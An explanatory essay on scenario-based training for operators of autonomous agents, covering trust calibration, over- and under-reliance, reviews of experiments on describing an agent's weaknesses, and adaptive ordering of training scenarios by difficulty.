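# Scenario-based training for human operators who work with autonomous agents

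## Trust, reliance and training in simulators

In scenario-based training, instructors build simulated situations that require particular skills, so that they can observe and correct those skills as trainees practise. Pilots, soldiers and hospital teams have learned this way for decades. Newer trainees include operators of autonomous agents, which are software or robots that choose and carry out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. An operator directs the agent, supervises it or works alongside it, and is responsible for the result. Operators have to learn how to run the equipment, but it is harder to learn when to go along with the agent.

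*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes an experimental task in which an operator searches satellite data for ground troops with help from a simulated autonomous system. The system analyses data from up to nine satellites and displays whether it found troops in the data from each. The operator can accept each verdict or open a review, which shows three pieces of the underlying data and how confident the system is. The system is right 84% of the time in one version and 67% in the other, and nobody tells the operator either figure.

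Over-reliance is accepting the agent's output when it is wrong, as when an operator accepts a false verdict and a troop movement goes unreported. Under-reliance is overruling verdicts that were correct. Older papers use "misuse" and "disuse" for roughly the same pair. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review on which much of the later literature builds, gives real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Both failures can also occur in a single setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a computer, reported a rate of 3.9% for missed opportunities to use the computer and 1.7% for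 people being misled by it.

Over-reliance can lead to errors of commission or omission. An analyst who passes on a system's false report of troops makes a commission error by following wrong advice. If troops are present but the analyst doesn't look because the system flagged nothing, that is an omission error. Many omission errors stem from complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Lee and See describe experiments in which people whose only job was to watch the automation caught almost all of its failures, while people who also had other tasks missed far more. To test whether inexperienced participants or an unrealistic number of faults explained the results, researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, and the findings held.

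### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting, delegating, checking or overriding. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust the agent but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects trust and reliance. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid cited by Lee and See, the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers were sure of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one.

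Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability, but a match on average is of little use by itself. Suppose an agent is always right about images taken under clear skies but only 40% of the time under cloud, and a third of the images are cloudy. The agent is then right 80% of the time overall. An operator who gives it 80% credence for every image is perfectly calibrated on average, but trusts it too little on clear images and too much on cloudy ones.

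Lee and See name three qualities that this operator's trust lacks. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the agent's capability from one moment or situation to the next. Functional specificity is how closely trust matches the capability of each of the agent's functions. *There's no "I" in HAT*, by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of soldiers who trust a combat drone to fly and avoid obstacles but not to identify enemy assets and fire without approval. Resolution is how finely trust separates good performance from bad. If an analyst trusts the 67% system about as much as the 84% one, that trust has poor resolution.

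The terminology for trust and reliance is not settled. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. In medicine, *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* uses "overreliance" for seeking or following AI input that adds no value, and "overtrust" for accepting AI advice without enough scrutiny.

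### Why more trust is not the goal

Whether trainees trust the agent more after a course is a poor measure of the course. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended training techniques that "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the list containing that recommendation. Lee and See had already warned against aiming for more trust: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

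An agent gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. When the operator rejects one, they work the case out by hand and get it right 75% of the time, sometimes reaching the same answer as the agent. Before training, the operator accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. They work out the other 12 cases by hand and get 9 right, for a total of 85 correct decisions.

| Operator | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Cases worked by hand | Correct decisions |
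|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 12 | 12 | 85 |
| After learning to discriminate | 70 | 4 | 26 | 89.5 on average |
| After learning general distrust | 48 | 12 | 40 | 78 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

If R is the number of right recommendations accepted and W the number of wrong ones accepted, the expected score is R + 0.75 × (100 − R − W), which simplifies to 75 + 0.25R − 0.75W. Each right recommendation the operator accepts adds a quarter of a correct decision to the expected score, and each wrong one subtracts three quarters. The operator who learned to tell them apart rejected 6 more right recommendations, which lowered the expected score by 1.5, and 8 more wrong ones, which raised it by 6.

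The distrustful operator caught no more bad advice than the untrained one and rejected 28 more good recommendations. Acceptance fell from 88 to 60 for this operator, but it also fell from 88 to 74 after the successful training, and scores on a trust questionnaire could well have fallen in both cases too. The most trusting operator in the table, who accepts everything, does worse than the untrained one. The rate of under-reliance is also misleading on its own, since the successful training raised the number of good recommendations rejected from 4 to 10.

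The size of the benefit depends on how well the operator performs without the agent. If the operator gets only half the manual cases right, the same shift in acceptances raises the score from 82 to 83, which would hardly justify a course. The example also leaves out time. Discrimination more than doubled the number of cases to do by hand, and Rebensky and colleagues list extra workload among the drawbacks of too little trust.

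Real data also show that trust does not always go with good reliance. Lee and See report an experiment that used a complacency scale meant to capture a general readiness to trust automation. High scorers detected 53.4% of automation failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what their scores would suggest. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability more accurately but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a simulated-drone experiment reported in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), the training that kept trust steadier did not improve performance more than control training did.

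### Building a scenario

Free play in a simulator won't reliably teach trainees to tell when they should rely on an agent, because the situations that require this judgment may never arise. Designers of aviation training developed an event-based method in which they first choose the skill to teach and then script a scenario that requires it.

Suppose the skill is noticing when the satellite system faces conditions it handles badly, such as thick cloud. The designer plants an event that requires this skill. Twelve minutes into the exercise, while the trainee is dealing with a radio message, a cloudy image arrives with vehicles half visible at one edge, and the system classifies it as empty. The designer decides beforehand what a good response would be, say opening the review within a minute and overruling the classification. During the exercise, an instructor or a software log records what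 the trainee does. Afterwards, the instructor goes through the event with the trainee and explains why the cloud was a reason to check the image more closely. Because the event, the expected response and the feedback are all based on the same skill, a failure points to something specific the trainee has yet to learn.

The scenario also needs cloudy images that the system classifies correctly, so that a trainee who always overrules the agent makes errors. If the script contained only failures, a trainee could pass by overruling the agent every time, and leave with the general distrust that scored 78 in the table. Designers can also present scenarios in order of increasing demand, known as graded difficulty, and add scaffolding, which is temporary help such as prompts or hints that the instructor withdraws as the trainee improves.

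Operators have little chance to learn any of this on the job, because good equipment seldom fails. If an agent errs once in a thousand verdicts and a trainee sees a hundred verdicts per shift, about nine shifts in ten will pass without an error. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Evolution in Training* describes the same problem in aviation, where aircraft have become so reliable that crews meet fewer abnormal situations and emergencies in flight. Anania and colleagues cite a 1983 warning that makes this lack of practice more serious: when automation fails, operators need the skills it had taken over from them, in a situation already too severe for the automation to handle.

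Safety is the other reason to use simulators. Anania and colleagues point out that bringing unmanned vehicles into exercises early in their development is riskier, which favours virtual versions. A simulator can also stand in for an agent that nobody has built yet. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the agent while participants believe it is a machine, so experimenters can script the exact mistakes they want to study.

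Simulation can only partly reproduce trust, because trust by definition involves vulnerability and a trainee at a simulator has little to lose. Checking an agent's work may also be easier in a half-hour exercise than in the sixth hour of a night shift. A good score on the day therefore doesn't show whether trainees will keep the skill after a delay (retention) or use it in situations or with agents that the training did not include (transfer).

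### What the experiments measure

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to measure trust. People rate their agreement with statements about the system, using general trust-in-automation scales or newer ones such as the Trust in AI Scale, which measures qualities such as ability and integrity separately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, criticizes much research for still using a single global rating, since calibration is how well trust matches capability. Researchers can tell whether a rating of five out of seven is too high or too low only by comparing it with the agent's record, which some studies lack. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, for example, did not measure system performance and relied on people's own judgement of whether their trust matched it, which may be wrong.

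Acceptance and override rates measure behaviour, which is closer to what matters, but raw rates mix good and bad advice, as the invented example showed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched their answer after seeing its advice. Neither rate shows whether people were right to follow the advice unless it is calculated separately for correct and incorrect advice. In the example, over-reliance falls from 12 in 20 to 4 in 20 with discrimination training and stays at 12 in 20 with general distrust.

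Even the split count can't show whether a person who agreed with correct advice would have reached the same answer alone. Many researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and another after it, so they can look only at cases where the advice and the first answer differed. Relative AI reliance measures how often people with a wrong first answer switched to the AI's right one, and relative self-reliance measures how often people with a right first answer kept it against wrong advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a procedure with two or more steps. This kind of procedure suits a laboratory better than a control room, where an operator rarely gets to write down an answer before the agent acts. The extra step may also make people think harder than they would at work.

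*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that some studies count agreement with an AI's predictions as evidence about trust calibration, while others count it as evidence about appropriate reliance, although the two concepts are different. A finding about "trust" may therefore rest on questionnaire answers or on participants' clicks. The 22 experiments also provide limited evidence about professionals, because 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers.

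Task scores measure outcomes, such as correct decisions, targets found or time taken. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions. Employers care about outcomes, but outcomes depend on the agent as well as the operator. If an agent that is 80% accurate is replaced with one that is 90% accurate, an operator who accepts every recommendation will score ten percentage points higher without having learned anything.

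A human-autonomy team has at least one person and one autonomous agent whose tasks depend on each other, so information has to reach the right member in time. The usual measure is the anticipation ratio, the information members send to teammates divided by the information they request from them. A team that sends 60 items and makes 40 requests has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio above one means that members "push" more information unasked than they "pull" by asking (Butchibabu, 2016). Earlier studies cited in that paper found that teams which shifted towards pushing worked faster under time pressure and made fewer errors under heavy workload.

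The ratio can also rise because people have given up asking for information. If the same team sends its 60 items but makes only 20 requests, the ratio doubles to 3, just as it would if people no longer needed to ask. Pushing information also requires a shared understanding of who needs what. McCormack, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Team Performance and Coordination in a Mixed Human-Synthetic Team Training Environment*, expect that understanding to be limited in new teams and in teams that have just added a synthetic member, which are often the teams that most need training.

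### What the National Academies found

A National Academies committee reviewed research on people working with AI at the request of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Its report, *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has a chapter on training. The committee had no doubt that training helps all-human teams, and it singled out three methods with decades of consistently positive results. In procedural training, team members practice a standard way of working. In cross-training, they learn each other's duties. Perturbation training deliberately disrupts the task so that the team has to adapt, and it did better than cross-training in at least one direct comparison.

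The committee found that, of all the knowledge and resources for team training, there were "none explicitly devoted to human-AI teams". It was an open question whether the established methods would work with an artificial teammate, and the committee wanted each of them adapted and then tested. Its ten research gaps include the effect of training on trust within the team. The committee also held that teams should train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so that they can cope when the system fails. People often want an artificial teammate to be at least as good as a human one, so the committee asked for training material on what the agent can and cannot do.

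That verdict concerns teams, and it is a little too pessimistic for single operators. Lee and See had already cited work from 2000 in which training made trust more appropriate when the reliability of air traffic controllers' decision aids varied with the situation. Some of the ten gaps are also dated. The committee worried about agents that could not fully understand natural language, but language models have since largely removed that obstacle. They have also widened another gap. Agents change with every update, and the committee noted that the training would need constant reassessment to keep up.

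Progress on the rest has been slow. In *Team Training in the Age of AI*, written for the training group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Asiala and McCarthy (2025) still used the committee's six research objectives as their priorities. They also asked whether a practice agent should be more or less helpful at the start of training if trainees are to learn to trust it without relying on it too much, a design question that was still unsettled. Researchers have continued to test teamwork training directly. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026), a journal study, examined whether people can efficiently learn the skills of working in a team with an AI agent.

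## What operators need to know about the agent

Operators usually need to know how often an agent succeeds at each kind of task, as well as how often it succeeds overall. OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how unevenly those agents perform. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), from August to mid-October the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at watching for problems while a new model trained. For writing the code that serves finished models to users, the estimate was 25%. Success here means finishing without a person stepping in.

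If a researcher gives the agents equal numbers of these two tasks, they succeed 52% of the time, an average as unhelpful as the one for clear and cloudy satellite images. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the average rises to 68%, even though the agents haven't improved.

This makes OpenAI's trend harder to interpret. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that stronger models and better choices about delegation could both explain the rise. Better delegation would also be encouraging, because it would mean researchers were learning what the agents can do.

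Operators also need to know how the agent fails, which separate success rates for each task don't show. From a 25% success rate, the researcher can expect trouble with serving code, but can't tell whether a failed attempt will end in an error message or in code that looks finished. Code that looks finished takes far more checking, and researchers who run several agents at once have little time for it. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once.

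People can also misuse an accurate percentage. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes a 2002 laboratory study in which some participants agreed with an automated aid about as often as they were told it was right. When told it was right 80% of the time, they accepted roughly 80% of its recommendations. If the questions are yes-or-no and a participant can't tell good advice from bad, this strategy gives the right answer 68% of the time: 64% from accepting correct advice (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% from rejecting wrong advice (0.2 × 0.2). Accepting every recommendation would give the right answer 80% of the time.

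Reliability figures are still useful. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying targets in combat, in which participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. But an operator also needs to know which recommendations to accept. One solution is for the aid to indicate its confidence in each recommendation. Woroch and colleagues cite a 1988 finding that people made better use of alerts labelled with how likely the problem was, such as "possible signal" or "likely signal". Where an agent can't supply a trustworthy label, operators have to learn for themselves which conditions it handles badly.

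### Telling operators where the agent is weak

Situation-specific reliability is how often an agent is right under particular conditions. The idea of training operators on it goes back to Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), whose work was also a foundation for Lee and See's account of calibrated trust, according to Mehrotra and colleagues.

*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) tested such training on air traffic controllers. In a real-time simulation, the controllers used an automated tool to help them look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, where some aircraft deviated from their flight plans. Before the experiment, one group learned that the tool would do worse in free flight.

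Those controllers did trust the tool less in free flight, but they performed no better overall than the others. They reported more of the real conflicts and also more conflicts that didn't exist, which means they had become more willing to report a conflict without getting better at recognising one.

The training also led controllers to describe themselves on a questionnaire as more willing in general to accept the tool's judgements without question, which Masalonis considered mostly appropriate. This willingness was related to trust in the tool only among untrained controllers, perhaps because the trained ones were going by the situation instead of a general feeling about the tool.

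Fourteen years later, Masalonis took part in a similar test for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Woroch and colleagues report. Sixteen volunteers with no experience of managing traffic flow rerouted flights around storms. In each scenario, they had four minutes to reroute five flights and could choose from six open routes for each flight. Routes scored points for good weather, little congestion and short delays. Participants had to select a route to see these details, which took three seconds to load each time.

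In most scenarios, a software tool recommended either one or three routes for each flight. When it was reliable and recommended one, that route was the best for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, it never recommended the best route. With one route already displayed, looking up the other five for every flight would mean spending 75 of the 240 seconds just waiting.

The tool came in two versions, one for eastbound flights from San Francisco to Denver and the other for westbound flights from New York to Chicago. Airline dispatchers and air traffic staff had supposedly helped to develop both. Each version worked well only in its own direction. All the participants knew that the tool's reliability would vary, but only half saw three extra slides explaining when and kept a summary card.

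In scenarios without the tool, the two groups scored the same. With it, the trained group scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089; the usual threshold is 0.05). The difference depended on how busy people were. Participants also had to answer messages and report congested airspace, and when these interruptions were few, the groups performed alike. When there were two and a half times as many, the trained group did clearly better (p = 0.010). Woroch and colleagues' explanation is that people with time to spare could compare the routes themselves, while busy people had to accept some recommendations without checking them, and the slides helped them choose which.

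The trained participants also distinguished more clearly between reliable and unreliable scenarios. On a ten-point scale, they rated the tool's performance 7.2 in reliable scenarios and 4.0 in unreliable ones, while the untrained group rated it 5.5 and 4.8. Only the trained group said they relied on the tool more when it was reliable.

Neither experiment found that describing an agent's weaknesses put trainees off using it. The controllers in the 2003 study became more accepting of their tool in general, and the trained novices in the 2017 study said they were more likely than the untrained ones to use the agent's recommendations. Both results come from questionnaires, though, and the later study had only eight people in each group.

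The experiment also gave training an unusually good chance to work. The experimenters made the pattern hard for untrained participants to discover, and even gave the tool a different name in those participants' practice scenarios. Operators at work can sometimes notice such patterns on their own. Few real agents have weaknesses that can be explained in three slides, and someone has to identify those weaknesses first, although software can sometimes learn the rules from past cases.

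### Reading about an agent or practising with it

Trainees can also learn how an agent behaves by working with it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared this with reading a description of the agent. They recruited 60 people at a university, nearly all of whom played or had played video games regularly. In a simulated surveillance mission, each participant flew one aircraft and the agent flew another. Together they had to classify targets as neutral or hostile, which they could do from a safe distance, and identify the hostile targets' weapons, which meant flying within their range. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

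Participants could control the agent in three ways. In automatic mode, it decided what to search for and where. In priorities mode, the participant made those two choices and the agent planned its own path. In override mode, the participant sent it to a particular point or told it to stop.

Twenty people read a six-page description of the agent's algorithms, strengths and weaknesses, modelled on the "model cards" that developers publish with machine-learning models. Another twenty flew a practice round with the agent, in which mistakes had no consequences. The remaining twenty learned only that the agent would help with the search and how to give it commands. The two groups that didn't practise with the agent flew a training round alone, so everyone had tried the controls. All 60 then flew four rounds of four minutes each and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in given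 situations.

| Result | Read the description | Practised with the agent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score per round | 1287 | 1295 | 1275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Mean quiz score (of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Correct on choosing between a near target and a distant cluster | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Correct on detours while flying to an assigned area | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Correct on when the agent favours one area | 45% | 47% | 30% |

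The highest and lowest mean scores differ by 20 points, the number awarded for classifying two targets. Neither form of preparation produced a measurable gain in performance. Readers' scores varied less than the others', but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.184), and neither was the difference in quiz scores (p = 0.37). A study with only 20 people per group will often miss effects that aren't large, so preparation may have helped a little.

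The quiz answers suggest that even the readers hadn't absorbed the details. In automatic mode, the agent favoured a quarter of the map if it held at least seven more unknown targets than the next fullest quarter. Fewer than half the readers correctly answered a question about what the agent would do if the difference was six. In interviews, most participants dismissed the formulas behind such choices as too complex to use during play. They valued a general understanding of how the agent picked targets and planned its path, which 23 people mentioned, and knowledge of its strengths and weaknesses, which 13 mentioned.

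### How preparation changed the way people played

All three groups kept the agent in priorities mode more than 70% of the time. In the remaining time, readers used override mode more than the other groups (p = 0.031) and automatic mode less (p = 0.025). Those who had practised used automatic mode more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). Many of them had tried it in the practice round, and eight said it worked well, compared with two people in the other groups combined. Six people who hadn't practised with the agent said they were reluctant to use automatic mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake.

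Both prepared groups were more likely than the unprepared one to send the agent to identify weapons (p = 0.021), which made sense given its tougher aircraft. Readers tended to go further and leave all the dangerous work to the agent, but the share of weapons it identified did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.115). Bowers and colleagues ran many comparisons, so a few of the results just under 0.05 could be due to chance.

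Leaving the dangerous work to the agent was safe but limited the score. A participant who did this typically earned about 1300 points, with 600 for classifying every target and 700 for finishing undamaged. To score much higher, the team had to finish early, which earned 15 points for each second left, but the agent couldn't identify all the weapons in time by itself. A participant who helped it might lose five of their ten health points, worth 70 points each, but finish 30 seconds early. They would gain 450 points for time and lose 350 for damage, ending 100 points ahead. If the team didn't finish early, the participant would end 350 points behind. Many participants lost more points from damage than they gained from time, but the best players earned both bonuses.

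Bowers and colleagues conclude that the description made readers fixate on the safe strategy. Whether that is a fault depends on the mission. In the game, the penalty for losing one's own aircraft was 400 points, less than the bonus for finishing half a minute early. On a real mission, a commander might well prefer the readers' steadier results.

Eight readers repeatedly explained the agent's actions by its internal rules, compared with four people in the other two groups. People who had practised mostly described what they had seen it do. They did well on the quiz question about its flight path, which they could watch, but scored 47% on how it chose between targets, close to chance for a question with two answers. They also reported more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the others.

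Previous experience with AI did not replace either kind of preparation. Among participants who had read or practised, those with AI experience averaged 1.45 on the quiz and those without it averaged 2.11. Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants expected the agent to behave like systems they already knew. Some participants without AI experience believed that all machine-learning systems keep learning as they operate. A good description of the agent should therefore also correct operators' likely misconceptions.

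By the last two rounds, the groups were playing similarly. The unprepared participants had started sending the agent after weapons too, and those who had practised were using automatic mode less. Preparation had mainly given people a head start of about eight minutes of play. Eight of the readers said they had needed a round or two before they could use the description.

An operator whose first mistakes could be fatal may still need that head start. Eight minutes was enough only because the agent followed fixed rules and its main advantage was easy to notice. An operator would have to learn about rare failures from written warnings or staged scenarios, though a warning may not have the same effect as experiencing the failure.

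### Whether to combine the methods

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description with structured practice and free experimentation. This is sensible because readers learned rules that were hard to notice during play, and practice made people more willing to try the agent's automatic mode. But none of the 60 participants received both the description and practice, so the experiment can't show whether combining them would provide both benefits. Readers might remain just as cautious after a practice round, or the practice might make most of the description unnecessary. A fourth group that read the description and then practised would have helped settle this.

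The experiment also doesn't show whether either method teaches people when to rely on an agent. The agent gave no advice that participants could wrongly accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire, but Bowers and colleagues report no results from it. The rerouting study provides better evidence on reliance, because three slides and a card improved the decisions of busy people. The slides left out formulas and explained only when the tool would do well or badly, so a description should probably start with that. For OpenAI's agents, that would mean giving success rates for each kind of task. The rates would need dates, because a description written in March would have been badly out of date by October.

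## Ordering scenarios from easy to hard

Once trainees know roughly what an agent does well and badly, the instructor has to decide what they should practise first. Instructors usually start with easy scenarios and move on to harder ones, but a scenario with an autonomous agent can be hard in more than one way.

The designer can make the satellite exercise harder by sending more images per minute or by making the agent's errors harder to spot. Anyone who opens the review will notice if the agent has overlooked a column of trucks on an open road, but may miss two vehicles half hidden by cloud. The designer can also change how much authority the agent has. The agent might show its verdict and wait for approval, or send the report itself and give the operator a minute to withdraw it.

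The operator's workload, the agent's authority and the subtlety of its errors don't rise and fall together. Giving the agent more authority usually reduces the operator's work but makes supervision harder, because errors can take effect before anyone has looked. A quiet exercise with one subtle error may be harder than a hectic one with obvious errors. If a course's only difficulty setting controls workload, trainees can reach the top level without ever having had a good reason to doubt the agent.

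### A route through 625 scenarios

Software can order scenarios by difficulty once designers have described what makes a job hard. McConville, Marcus and colleagues (2025) show how in *Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption in Human-Machine Teaming Training Scenarios*, using a task in which an operator rounds up a group of autonomous underwater vehicles. The vehicles can communicate only at short range, so the operator steers an uncrewed boat close to them, gathers them and guides them to a collection point before time runs out. The operator has to steer the boat around obstacles, which the vehicles avoid by themselves.

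The method has four sources of complexity for this job: the number of vehicles, how widely they are scattered, the number of obstacles and the size of the obstacles. Designers rate each source from 0 (minimally present) to 4 (the highest level likely), so four numbers describe any scenario. Scenario [2,2,0,0] has a moderate number of vehicles, moderately scattered, in nearly open water, so it mainly exercises collecting. Scenario [2,0,2,2] has the vehicles close together among obstacles, so it mainly exercises driving. With five possible ratings for each source, there are 625 possible scenarios.

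Each scenario becomes a point in a graph, and lines join scenarios that differ by a small step. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, then searches for a path from [0,0,0,0] to [4,4,4,4]. It works outwards from the start, recording the shortest distance found so far to each point, and always continues from the unexplored point closest to the start.

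The algorithm narrows the possible routes less than the designers' own choices do. If every step raises one rating by one, the shortest route takes 16 steps, and there are 63,063,000 routes of that length (16! divided by 4! four times). One of them raises the number of vehicles to the maximum before anything else changes, which would make a very odd course. To narrow the choice, McConville and colleagues make the route pass through [3,3,0,0], where trainees show they can collect, and [3,0,3,3], where they show they can drive. They also penalise abrupt increases in variance and rule out steps that lower the total of the four ratings.

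The resulting route has 20 scenarios, 11 of which appear here.

| Scenario | Number of vehicles | Scatter | Number of obstacles | Size of obstacles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 13 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
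| 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Up to scenario 7, the route alternates between scattering the vehicles more widely and adding more of them. It must then reach the driving waypoint, where the vehicles are close together again. Reducing the scatter alone would lower the total, so the steps to scenarios 8, 9 and 10 each take one point off the scatter and add one to the number or size of the obstacles. This keeps the total at 6 while the emphasis moves from collecting to driving. The obstacles then increase until scenario 13, the scatter returns by scenario 16, and the last four steps bring every rating to its maximum.

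Adding up ratings assumes that every point adds the same amount of difficulty. A few more vehicles might trouble trainees far more than slightly larger obstacles, and large obstacles might matter only when there are many of them. Data from trainees could provide better estimates of how much difficulty each step adds. McConville and colleagues worry more about the choice of sources of difficulty, since different training developers might list different ones for the same job, and a poor list could make the simulator unfit for its purpose.

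### Adjusting the route to the trainee

The 20 scenarios are only a starting plan. The simulator generates each exercise from its four ratings, so it can easily produce one outside that plan. After every scenario, the software selects the next one based on the trainee's performance and cognitive load, which is the burden on working memory.

The system measures performance as the time taken to finish, or as the percentage of the task completed if time runs out. To measure cognitive load, it puts heart-rate variability, the skin's electrical response and the trainee's own workload rating on the standard NASA-TLX questionnaire on a common scale, then combines them into one number. Performance and load together place the trainee in one of nine regions of a grid, each with a prescribed response.

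The software may repeat the scenario with an explanation of the goal or the skills involved, or send the trainee back to the last level they could manage or to the tutorial. Trainees who are coping move forward by a full or half step. As an intermediate response, the software may keep the total difficulty the same but adjust the scenario to whichever skill is holding the trainee back, or make the scenario easier overall while keeping that skill demanding.

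Measuring load as well as performance makes sense because two trainees can finish in the same time with very different amounts of effort. The one who barely managed probably needs another scenario at that level. But combining heart rate and the trainee's own rating into one load score can hide disagreement between them. A trainee whose heart races because they dislike being tested may still rate the task as easy, and the average would look like moderate load.

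McConville and colleagues also want courses to train people to a set level of competence, however long that takes, whereas many armed forces fix the training time and accept whatever competence results. *Competency-based simulation training for procedural skills* (Vermylen, Cohen and Cook, 2025), a meta-analysis in medicine, offers some support for the competence-based approach. It found that competency-based simulation improved skills much more than other simulation training did, but had only small benefits for clinical practice and patients.

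### Adding the agent's errors to the route

*Cognitive Load-Based Curriculum Adaption* presents a method but reports no trainee results, so it is unknown whether its route teaches better than any other. It also omits the part of the job that matters most for reliance, because none of the four sources concerns how reliable the vehicles are. The vehicles' level of automation stays at 7 on a ten-level scale throughout, and the display always shows every vehicle's position accurately. McConville and colleagues say it is essential for operators to understand an autonomous system's failure modes, but a trainee could complete all 20 scenarios without encountering one.

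Suppose designers added a fifth rating for how hard the vehicles' errors are to spot. At 0, a faulty vehicle raises an alarm. At 2, it stops without warning, and at 4, it drifts away so slowly that its track looks normal for several minutes. There would then be 3,125 possible scenarios, and the route would end at [4,4,4,4,4]. If the route otherwise kept its shape, it would need four more steps, for a total of 24 scenarios.

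Without another waypoint, the algorithm might put those four steps at the very end. Trainees would then practise spotting faulty vehicles only when they were already handling the largest herd and the worst obstacles. A waypoint at [3,0,0,0,3] would instead let them look for fairly subtle errors in open water, with the vehicles close together. From the end of the collecting stage, the route could get there by trading scatter for subtlety:

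[3,3,0,0,0] → [3,2,0,0,1] → [3,1,0,0,2] → [3,0,0,0,3]

It could then trade the errors for obstacles on the way to the driving waypoint at [3,0,3,3,0], and combine everything afterwards. This route has 27 scenarios: one for the start, 20 for the rises in the total and six for the trades. The practice in supervising the agent seems worth the seven extra scenarios.

The new rating should measure only how subtle the errors are. Designers would have to set how often errors occur separately, so that trainees don't do better at the higher levels simply by distrusting the agent in general.

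The rules for moving trainees forward would also need to change. A trainee who guides nine of ten vehicles home but never notices the tenth drifting away has completed 90% of the task, and their pulse is calm because they weren't checking. The software's measurements of this complacent trainee would look much like those of a skilled one who is ready for something harder. Distinguishing between them would require a separate score for whether, and how quickly, they noticed the fault.

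### Fixed and adaptive schedules

Researchers have studied for decades whether gradual increases in difficulty help at all, mostly without autonomous agents. A 2013 meta-analysis by Wickens, Hutchins, Carolan and Cumming pooled the experiments. Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014) report its figures in *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, written for the US Army. The main measure was a transfer ratio, which is the post-training test score of the group that received the training method divided by that of the comparison group. A ratio of 1.3 means the first group did 30% better.

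Across all methods of increasing difficulty, the ratio was 1.22, from 30 comparisons. The standardised difference, available for only 15 comparisons, was 0.03, which is close to zero. How the difficulty increased mattered much more. When it rose in response to each trainee's performance, the benefit relative to a fixed schedule was 36%. When it rose in preset steps regardless of performance, trainees did 23% worse on the later test.

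A preset schedule will be wrong for many people. Some reach the hard scenarios before they have mastered the easy ones, while others spend half the course on a version of the task too simple to teach them anything. By this reading, giving everyone the same 20 scenarios in the same order is the worse form of the method.

The 36% needs some caution because the analysts treated several results from the same experiment as if they were independent, which makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is. With both kinds of schedule included, increasing difficulty gave a 39% benefit on immediate tests but a 5% loss on delayed ones. It gave a 32% benefit when the test was about as difficult as the training but a 30% loss on new but similar tasks, which matters because an operator's real work seldom matches the last training scenario.

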